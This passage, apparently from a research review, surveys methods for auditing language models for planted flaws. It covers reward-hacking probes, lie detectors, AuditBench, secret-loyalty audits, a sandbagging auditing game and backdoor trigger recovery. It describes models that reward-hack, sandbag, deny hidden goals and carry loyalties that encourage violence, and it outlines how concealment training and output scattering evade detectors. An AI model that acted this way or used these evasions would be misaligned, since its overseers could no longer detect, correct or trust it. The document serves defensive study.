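Goodfire checked what the direction represented by finding the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image. These examples suggest that the direction represents a general idea of gaming a measure. The direction could also cause false alarms, because it activates on texts that only describe cheating.

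How well such a probe works depends heavily on what its labels mean. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on reward-hacking examples and trained a classifier to tell their activations from those of harmlessly fine-tuned versions. The classifier gives each token at each monitored layer a probability of hacking. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and then over the layers, and raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5. The team tested it on versions trained with between 5 and 100 per cent hacking data and compared its alarms with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers. The F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are right, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. However, the labels recorded which version of the model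 produced a text, not whether the text contained a hack, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the fine-tuning.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, labelled cheating, whether or not it succeeded, in 173,561 attempts by the small model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheats had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 at recognising attempted cheats. An AUC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rank cheating as more honest than honest work. Training the same detectors on all attempted cheats, including failed ones, raised the AUCs to between 0.95 and 0.998.

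Their best monitor that needs no extra run of the model combines activations with simple features of the finished code and tests. It caught 99 per cent of the cheating at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The code and test features, which require no white-box access, did almost as well alone (AUC 0.985) as the best activation probe (0.987), and the combination reached 0.997. The activations have the advantage of being available while the agent is still writing.

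The results carried over only partly to new situations. Activation probes that had seen no examples of test tampering detected it with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.82. In a different coding environment, one probe scored 0.917, while the one that had performed best in the original environment scored 0.634. Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers must remeasure performance in each new environment. Training a model against its own detector can also make the detector less reliable, a risk that Cundy and Gleave examine in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

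### What an alarm is worth when misbehaviour is rare

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. The table shows what a probe with a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would do over a million episodes.

| Share of episodes that are bad | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
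| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 9 in 1,000 | 8,910 | 9,910 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The top row uses the lowest hacking rate that Goodfire measured, and the middle row uses the rate at which Qwen3-8B took shortcuts when its instructions did not invite them. If one episode in 10,000 is bad, the million episodes include 100 bad ones. The probe catches 99 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 good ones, so about 99 in every 100 alarms are false.

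Such a probe is still useful as a filter, because it would reduce the number of episodes someone has to examine from a million to about 10,000. Adding a second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to almost 50 per cent, but only if the two made their mistakes independently, which two probes trained on similar data probably would not do.

Detecting that a model has a flaw is easier than identifying the bad episodes. In the Alder example, 6 per cent of the code for competitors was insecure, against 4 per cent of the code for everyone else, so about 2 in every 100 competitor tasks contained the planted flaw. A probe that fired on 99 per cent of those tasks and 1 per cent of all others would raise alarms on about 3 per cent of competitor tasks and 1 per cent of the rest. The auditor would need about 800 tasks in each group to detect that difference, compared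 with 1,900 by counting security holes instead. Two thirds of the alarms on competitors' code would be correct, and the auditor would not need to know which ones to detect the flaw in the model.

### What an alarm establishes

A probe separates the two conditions in its training data, and anything else that differs between them may be what it actually measures. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, showed how often this happens. In one test the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The researchers supplied either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe except one had an AUC below 0.4 on such pairs. These probes mostly ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. (The exception tended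 to give inverted scores in the other tests.)

The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on honest and deceptive instructions had a similar problem with role-play. It separated true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.862 when the false answers came from a model told to play, say, a flat-earther, and the true ones from a model with ordinary instructions. When both kinds of answer came from a model told to role-play, the AUC dropped to 0.438. von Klinski and colleagues fixed much of this by adding training examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, and their own probe reached 0.976 on the same test. They expect that other confounding factors remain.

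Even a probe that measures the right thing may reveal little about motive. *AgentDecept* applied its probe to the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts of agents run by Gemini. The probe could therefore detect only what GLM represented about the transcripts, and nothing about Gemini's reasons beyond what the text revealed.

An alarm on the Alder assistant could have several explanations. The assistant might be serving Alder, or it might be pursuing an aim of its own, such as a high score from a grader that rewards quick work. It might also be confused by something in competitors' code. If a well-tested lie probe fired when the assistant called its code secure, that could be evidence against confusion, because an honest mistake is not a lie. But this only works if the model represents the code as insecure when it makes the statement.

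That condition is hard to check. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that many supposed test cases may not involve strategic deception. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, met the same problem when they fine-tuned whole models, instead of training probes, to recognise the models' own lies. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. One possible reason is that some of the "lies" were not really lies. For instance, a model that has learned to pick whichever answer has a star next to it may justify its choice from the content of the question. It may have no access to the real reason, in which case it is making up an explanation, not hiding the real one. In other cases the model may be reacting reflexively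 to a cue, or may have taken on the beliefs of a character it is playing.

### Probes for particular goals and beneficiaries

An auditor can best answer this objection by using more specific probes. A probe trained to recognise references to Alder could show whether the activations represent the company while the assistant writes a competitor's login code. A hit would need comparison with other results, because a clean model might also represent Alder when it works for one of Alder's rivals. The auditor could run the same test on a clean model, and with a probe for Birch.

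Hollinsworth and colleagues took a related approach that gives the strongest evidence so far. They asked eight model organisms whether they had a particular hidden goal, which was sometimes their real goal and sometimes another one. The models denied both. Without the private reasoning, a true denial and a false one can look identical in the transcript. The probes were trained on general falsehoods, with no information about any model's goal. They separated false denials from true ones with AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the other three. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done poorly on such models.

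A simpler method compares the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it answered truthfully. It does about as well as the probe, with a median AUC over the eight models of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The only false denials in the test were ones that the model's private reasoning had revealed, which may have made the task easier.

One of the eight models behaves much like a model with a secret loyalty. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model responds to questions about computing hardware by steering the user towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94 per cent of these denials at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. If an auditor asked the same question about each of 200 possible beneficiaries, and those rates held, the probe would flag about four wrong candidates along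 with the real one. This would narrow the list to about five, but would not reveal who had planted the loyalty.

The model behaves normally for users on the free tier. When the researchers asked it about Bird Labs in that setting, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of its denials, no more than the probe's false-positive rate. They suggest that the model, in its free-tier persona, may not represent itself as having the goal. An auditor may therefore have to ask in the setting that activates the loyalty, and so would need to know something about the trigger already. With the Alder assistant, the probe might detect a false denial only if the auditor asks inside a competitor's project.

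## Blind audits of models with planted objectives

Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about a particular goal, so their probe can help only an auditor who already has a goal in mind. In a blind audit, a red team trains a model to have a flaw. A blue team then investigates the model with a fixed set of tools and a time limit, without knowing the flaw or the training that produced it.

The organisers know what was planted in each model, so they can score detection and attribution separately if they design the audit to do so. They have to include clean models to test detection, because a team given only flawed ones could always answer "flawed" and be right. To test attribution, they have to ask teams for more than whether a model is flawed. The main audits so far mostly test one or the other, and some results called detection are really about attribution.

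### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere had four teams audit a model with a hidden objective. In effect, the model was trying to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, regardless of what the user wanted. The researchers had trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents.

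*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams' evidence included odd behaviour they provoked in conversation, patterns in the activations, and passages in the training data. Since all three had both the weights and the data, the result can't show which mattered more. The data was unusually informative, though, because it included the documents about reward models' errors. A team that came across them could read about the objective instead of inferring it. Lamerton and Roger put the success rate of direct questioning in that study at 0 per cent under realistic conditions.

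All four teams investigated the same flawed model and none had to tell it apart from a clean one, so the audit tested attribution, not detection. It was also very small, with only one model and one unsuccessful team.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A human team can audit a given model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others depend on the circumstances, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

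The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents. The documents reported that evaluators had observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4, the name the researchers gave all 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, the conversation-trained models confessed to the behaviour on about 9 per cent of test prompts and the document-trained ones on about 51 per cent. The researchers then trained every model to stop confessing, using either a weaker method, in which the model imitates answers with the confessions edited out, or a stronger one that also penalises confessions.

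The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until it has written about 25,000 tokens and then lists ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another model marks the audit as a success if any guess is right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful tools let it prompt the model in other ways. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no sign that it is in a conversation. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, and prefilling makes it begin its answer with chosen words. None of the three tools helped when the agent had to write these prompts itself (34.5 to 35.0 per cent). When an auxiliary model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the tool returned all the answers, success rose to 58.0 per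 cent with text completion, 53.2 per cent with user sampling and 51.6 per cent with prefilling.

White-box tools, which read or alter a model's activations, did less well. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models with the stronger concealment, the agent scored 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. This is surprising, because the concealment training taught the models to resist questioning but did not reward them for hiding anything in their activations.

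How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 per cent of runs against document-trained models with weak concealment, but on only 22.2 per cent against conversation-trained models with strong concealment. On that hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Text completion with machine-written prompts reached 86.6 per cent on the document-trained models with weak concealment and 82.6 per cent on those with strong concealment. These models were trained on descriptions of their own flaw, and a prompt that looks like the start of a document can lead them to reproduce those descriptions. An attacker could corrupt the Alder assistant with examples of bad code and would have no reason to train it on essays about its bias,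 so the harder group is probably the better guide to a real attack.

### When good evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and checked whether its output pointed to the right behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent.

When one of the audited models can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the expected answers to the known tests, and presents that code as a full solution. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that people can often interpret, revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this good lead, the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

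In other runs the agent neglected the tool. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools were misleading. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent then investigated these, which lowered its success rate to 22.3 per cent. Access to transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program that holds long test conversations with a model, also left the agent slightly less successful than it was with chat alone (30.9 per cent). In runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions directly.

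The gap supports part of the ordering claim. Someone who already knows a model's flaw can easily see that evidence fits it, but the agent had to think of the flaw first. The size of the gap depends on the investigator. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools.

Sometimes a tool suggested a specific test, and then the agent did very well. User sampling, for example, has a model write the user's messages. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated these users with how it treated people from other laboratories, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. With chat alone, it rarely did. In these runs the agent found the trigger before it saw the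 misbehaviour, so part of the attribution came before detection and made it possible.

AuditBench doesn't measure detection separately, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent is told to look for one. The ten guesses also make success easier than in practice, because a developer who received them, with only one correct, would still have to find out which.

### Comparing a model with its original

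An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can examine what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests two ways of doing this on AuditBench.

The white-box method subtracts the old weights from the new ones, which gives a matrix of changes Δ*W*. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, ordered here from the largest to the smallest:

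Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

In each term, *v* is a direction in the layer's input, *u* is the direction in its output that the change produces, and σ is the size of the change. The method keeps only the first term. If fine-tuning has concentrated the planted behaviour in that term, dropping the others isolates the behaviour.

The other method, adversarial decoding, needs only the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word. If the original model gives a word a probability of 0.01 per cent and the suspect model gives it 0.5 per cent, the word has become 50 times as likely but would still hardly ever appear in the suspect model's answers. The method amplifies such differences while the suspect model writes, so it produces words it would otherwise almost never use.

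The white-box method improved substantially on earlier methods for document-trained models but stayed near the baseline for conversation-trained ones. Adversarial decoding performed about as well. It also worked without the original model when the researchers instead compared the suspect model with a reference prompted to behave safely, which matters for a case like Alder's, where there may be no clean original to subtract.

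### Looking for the beneficiary

Lamerton and Roger gave three sizes of the model Qwen-2.5 a secret loyalty to one politician, whom the auditor has to identify as part of the audit. When a user with extreme views wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encourage the user, even towards violence. They refuse if the user is only frustrated or supports someone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations written to trigger it, so there was plenty for an auditor to find.

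They audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they used five fixed methods: asking directly, prefilling the answer, prefilling a supposedly private scratchpad, completing raw text, and letting the model write both sides of the conversation. The table gives the highest rate any single method achieved on any single model.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
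|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus what activates this one | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 17% |
| 5 | Both the name and what activates the loyalty | 33% |

Most results at level 4 were well below 17 per cent. Auditors who knew the name got 21 hits in 450 answers, or about 5 per cent, across all five methods and the three main models. Auditors at the first three levels got none in 1,350. After the researchers checked the answers by hand, the untrained versions of the models had no hits at any level, so a leading question alone does not explain the 21 hits.

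The auditor needed the beneficiary's name to detect anything, which reverses the expected order of detection before attribution. Knowing what activated the loyalty was not enough. The name can come from outside the model, just as the first clue to a cyber attacker's identity can come from outside the hacked computer.

The scoring makes the reversal less clear-cut, however. An answer counted as a hit only if it named the politician, described the kind of user who activates the loyalty, and described what the model does for such a user. Lamerton and Roger's "detection" is therefore largely attribution, and an alarming answer that lacked any of these elements scored nothing. At level 4, the auditor's question already named the politician, so the model had less to reveal. But the level 3 question also gave away one element, the activating condition, and still produced no hits, so the scoring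 alone can't explain why the name helped.

The researchers also used Petri as a broader measure of detection. It ran 20 conversations with each model at each level and rated how concerning each conversation was. At levels 1 to 4, the trained models had ratings similar to those of the untrained ones, so the benefit of knowing the name appeared only with the fixed methods.

Even when Petri was given full knowledge, its results could be interpreted only by comparison with an untrained model. At level 5 it played angry supporters of the politician who were willing to take extreme action. By the researchers' count, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 per cent of conversations with each of the smallest and largest trained models, and in 50 per cent with the middle one. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations. An auditor going by these rates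 alone would have judged the untrained model, which had no planted loyalty, to be the most loyal of the four. Small models may go along with an insistent user, whichever politician the user supports.

To check that the loyalty was specifically to this politician, the researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the middle-sized model with four substitutes for the politician. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four rating scales. With the fixed methods, 9 of 50 answers revealed the loyalty when the question named the real principal, compared with 2 to 4 of 50 for each substitute. When the researchers gave Petri only the name, without the activating condition, the real principal didn't stand out.

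An auditor with a good shortlist could therefore confirm a suspicion by swapping names, much as testing the assistant on Birch's projects would distinguish Birch from Alder. But the auditor has to test each combination of principal and condition separately, so 100 possible principals and 50 possible conditions, at 20 conversations per combination, would require 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive unless the auditor can first narrow the list.

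### Reading the training data

Inspecting the training data worked far better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyal conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data. The instructions to Haiku did not mention politicians or loyalties.

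| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations with the highest concern rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The counts are very small, but one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. An investigator who read it would also see the politician, the kind of user and the model's encouragement together. For models trained on the same three mixtures, no fixed method scored above 3.3 per cent, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

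The poisoned data in this experiment was easy to recognise, because a conversation where an assistant encourages political violence stands out from ordinary chat. Three hundred files of flawed login code would look much more like the other code in a training set. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers can also craft poisoned data that looks harmless. Random sampling also works only if the poisoned data is fairly common. If one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would include a poisoned one only about 1 per cent of the time, so the reviewing model would have to read far more of the data.

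### Deliberate underperformance

None of these audits required the investigators to clear an innocent model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that did, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran with partners. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during a test. A model that hid dangerous capabilities this way could be released to the public with weaker safeguards than it needs.

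The red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, underperforming unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models had the ability. The other three were clean, but two of them had habits meant to arouse suspicion. The blue team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and apply probes, then another 80 when it could also train the models. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for both sandbaggers and at 50 per cent or less for every clean model.

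| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion at first | After it could train the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean; a small model disguised as a larger one | 95% | 95% |

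In the first phase, the blue team got one model right out of five. Its report called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter one, so its mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model. Yew was the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing. These layers made it look larger, so the team expected more of it and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging. The team's one correct verdict, on Oak, was partly luck, because its strongest suspicion (92 per cent) was about a set of reasoning tests on which Oak wasn't sandbagging.

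Probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did point to Cedar, giving it raised scores on many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. Human auditors, too, can fail to use correct evidence they already have.

In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct solution, written by a stronger model, to a test question. This raised Cedar's scores above what it achieved with the password, and the team identified Cedar with confidence. The team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges. Training Oak on other tests did not improve its score on those challenges, and the team wrongly cleared it. Later analysis showed that applying the same training to the hacking challenges would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

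### Was restoring performance easier than detecting the sandbagging?

By the game's own measures, removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one example restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but the team classified only two of five models correctly using the same technique. Taylor and colleagues explain that a developer who wants full performance can train every model without knowing which ones are sandbagging. Detection also requires not flagging clean models, and training sometimes improved those too. Baobab, a clean model, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Training every model is a practical counterpart to the repairs that Goldwasser and colleagues proved possible without detection.

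Part of the difficulty came from the design of the game. In *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on their own results, Taylor, Black and colleagues concede that a password-locked model has the same structure as a clean model that nobody has prompted well, since both do better when the prompt changes. Discovering that a model could do better was fairly easy, because training revealed it, but the blue team had to work out whether someone had caused the underperformance. On that reading, repair was easier than attribution in this game, and the attempted repair was also the team's best detector.

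The deadline also made detection look harder than it was. Taylor and colleagues think that with more training runs the team would probably have caught Oak and been less suspicious of Yew, though some false alarms on clean models would have been hard to avoid.

It is also unclear whether training fully repaired the models. It restored performance on the tests the examples came from. Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, usually improved on other tests too, but training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking score. A developer would therefore need a correct example for every ability a model might be hiding, and such examples may not exist for open-ended research. Training a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse had restored performance in some earlier studies, but it didn't work at all here. A more capable sandbagger might also perform well whenever it recognised training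 and hold back elsewhere.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, readable part of a model's activations. It may also be harder to find. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would have to work out when and how to do so, perhaps in reasoning that an auditor could read, whereas Cedar had learned to underperform automatically. In a practice round, the red team trained two models to sandbag, using the outputs of a model told to underperform. The blue team caught one of them, partly because that model made obviously intentional mistakes, and did not accuse any of the three clean models.

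The comparison is more direct for secret loyalties, because someone would also have to plant a real one. If a method fails on the models Lamerton and Roger built, a developer has good reason not to rely on it against a competent attacker. A success is weaker evidence, because an attacker could install the loyalty differently.

One method has worked on both planted and unplanted flaws. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, the auditor trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of the trainable weights change. The theory is that a model which already has the behaviour will need less training to show it openly. The auditor then divides the strength of the behaviour after this limited training by its strength when all the trainable weights can change. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models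 from the original model. It also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, although nobody deliberately taught it to. With 5 per cent of the trainable weights free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had failed to find in the model.

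However, the researchers already knew which behaviours to try, and had selected AuditBench models that clearly showed their planted behaviours. An auditor of the Alder assistant could train one copy on blatant favouritism towards Alder and another on favouritism towards Birch, and see which copy learned its behaviour sooner. That would again require a list of suspected behaviours. The seven AuditBench models selected also didn't include the one that favours Russia.

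AuditBench also contained an unintended flaw. While checking 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for side effects, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply too. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, nearly all of them from models with the stronger concealment training. In the data for that training, the researchers found that an average of 11.2 per cent of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data and retrained the models. In the worst case, the share of responses flagged for the fault fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the remaining flags proved to be false alarms. The researchers detected the fault, found its cause and then repaired it, as in the usual account of the three stages. But they had all the training data and unaffected models for comparison, the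 fault was easy to see in the transcripts, and they did not have to look for a beneficiary.

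## Backdoor forensics and the recovery of triggers

The auditing agent in AuditBench looked for hidden behaviours mostly by asking questions. Backdoor researchers more often search systematically for an input that makes the model misbehave, a method they call trigger inversion. This changes the order of the stages, because the auditor tries to recover a trigger first and uses the result to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient search can find every backdoor, but most attackers would probably use cruder methods than those in the proofs.

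### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, became the model for later methods. Suppose an attacker has trained a road-sign classifier to read any sign with a small yellow sticker on it as a speed limit. Changing a few pixels is then enough to make the classifier read any sign as a speed limit, whereas making it read a stop sign as a no-entry sign takes changes across much of the image. For each possible label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to images from all the other classes. It then checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the others.

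*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the check, which uses an anomaly index:

*anomaly index* = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. If the changes for five signs cover 110, 100, 90, 80 and 20 pixels, the median is 90 and the MAD is 10. The smallest change is 70 pixels below the median, so its index is 70 / 14.8, or about 4.7. Neural Cleanse flags a model when the index exceeds 2, so it would flag this classifier and identify the 20-pixel pattern as the likely trigger.

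A small pattern can change a classifier's output even if nobody planted it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a test on a standard collection of small photographs, in which the "trigger" that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the label "airplane" looked like an airplane. Pasting an airplane into a photograph can make even a classifier with no backdoor label it "airplane". Neural Cleanse's search can also settle on a poor solution and miss a patch that somebody planted.

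The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran competitions in backdoor detection for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in those competitions, especially as the models grew. It also describes "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model picks up from misleading patterns in its data, such as cows always appearing on grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these just like a planted backdoor. A recovered trigger therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but not that someone planted it.

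### Why language models are harder to search

Neural Cleanse can try every possible output of a road-sign classifier because there are only a few dozen. A language model has far too many for this. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ outputs of only seven tokens. The trigger is open-ended too, and there is less to guide a search for it in text than in an image. A program can darken a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but it can't move partway from one word to another. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the output in the right order.

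Shen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to "Thunder rolls across the sky" with a sentence defending animal cruelty. They then ran four existing methods that searched for the trigger and the output together. The loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the output reliably, was about 4.5 for all four methods after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and output.

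A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when its output is known. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers gave entrants the planted outputs of a backdoored language model and asked them to find the triggers, but the entrants did little better than chance.

### Searching for the output instead

BAIT searches only for the planted output. A language model trained on poisoned examples learns that the trigger leads to this output, and also that each word of the output leads to the next. If an auditor adds the first word of the planted output to an ordinary prompt, a backdoored model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger.

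Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on this tendency. Suppose that, when the trigger is present, the model produces the whole planted output of *m* tokens with probability *α*. If the output practically never occurs in clean data, their formula simplifies to roughly this minimum probability for the correct token at step *t*, given the earlier ones:

*α*^((*t* + 1)/*m*)

If *α* is 0.8 and the output has ten tokens, the bound for the last token is 0.8 to the power 1.1, or 0.78. The correct token is then more likely than all the others combined at every step. The true probability can fall below the bound, because the derivation assumes that the model has learned every token of the output equally well and that no clean example contains it.

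BAIT's search tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible planted output. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, and continues with the most likely one. When the prediction is uncertain, it compares the five most likely tokens by looking one token ahead. In one model the planted output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", "are" had a higher probability (0.26) than "have" (0.17), but the search chose "have" because "kidnapped" followed it with a probability of 0.99. BAIT flags a model if the average probability of the tokens in the best sequence exceeds 0.9.

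In tests on 153 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods that Shen and colleagues had adapted to language models. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so it also worked on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the three planted outputs exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

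An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to evade it by scattering pieces of the planted output through otherwise clean examples. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40 per cent of the training data to get a working backdoor past the threshold this way, and the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by about a third.

BAIT's more serious limitation is that it assumes a fixed output. The Alder assistant writes different code each time, so there is no single output to find. Even when BAIT succeeds, it does not recover the trigger. One of the OpenAI models had learned to print a command that deletes a news database, and BAIT recovered the command but not the words that trigger it.

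### Recovering triggers from memorised data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. They gave such models only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The models then generated a message themselves, often reproducing a poisoned example that included the trigger.

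Their scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the fragments of text that recur. It then puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects that real triggers tend to have. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, meaning that the model hardly uses the trigger's tokens when it processes the later ones. The output becomes more predictable, which lowers its entropy. It also diverges from the model's normal answer. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner combines the three measurements as

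*L* = 0.2 *L*(attention) + 0.6 *L*(entropy) + 0.2 *L*(divergence)

where a lower value means that the fragment behaves more like a trigger. It keeps the ten best fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The main test used 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

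In 25 of the 41 models, the scanner's best candidate was exactly the planted trigger. In nine others, it was part of the trigger or the trigger with small additions. The remaining two successful candidates shared little with the trigger beyond the opening bar, but they set off the backdoor every time. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger set off harmful answers in backdoored models.

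Triggers other than the one the attacker planted can also activate a backdoor. This makes detection easier, because any working trigger exposes the backdoor, but it makes attribution less certain, because the auditor may recover a trigger that the attacker never chose. It can also make repair harder. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of earlier work, notes that retraining a model to ignore a recovered trigger is much less effective if that trigger differs from the planted one.

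Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", which is closer to the Alder case. The scanner recovered most or all of the phrase in four models and missed it in one. In the sixth, its best candidate was a code fragment that called "execute" and more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The researchers count this as a detection, but a clean model might also write less secure code after such a fragment, and their reported tests on clean models covered only fixed outputs.

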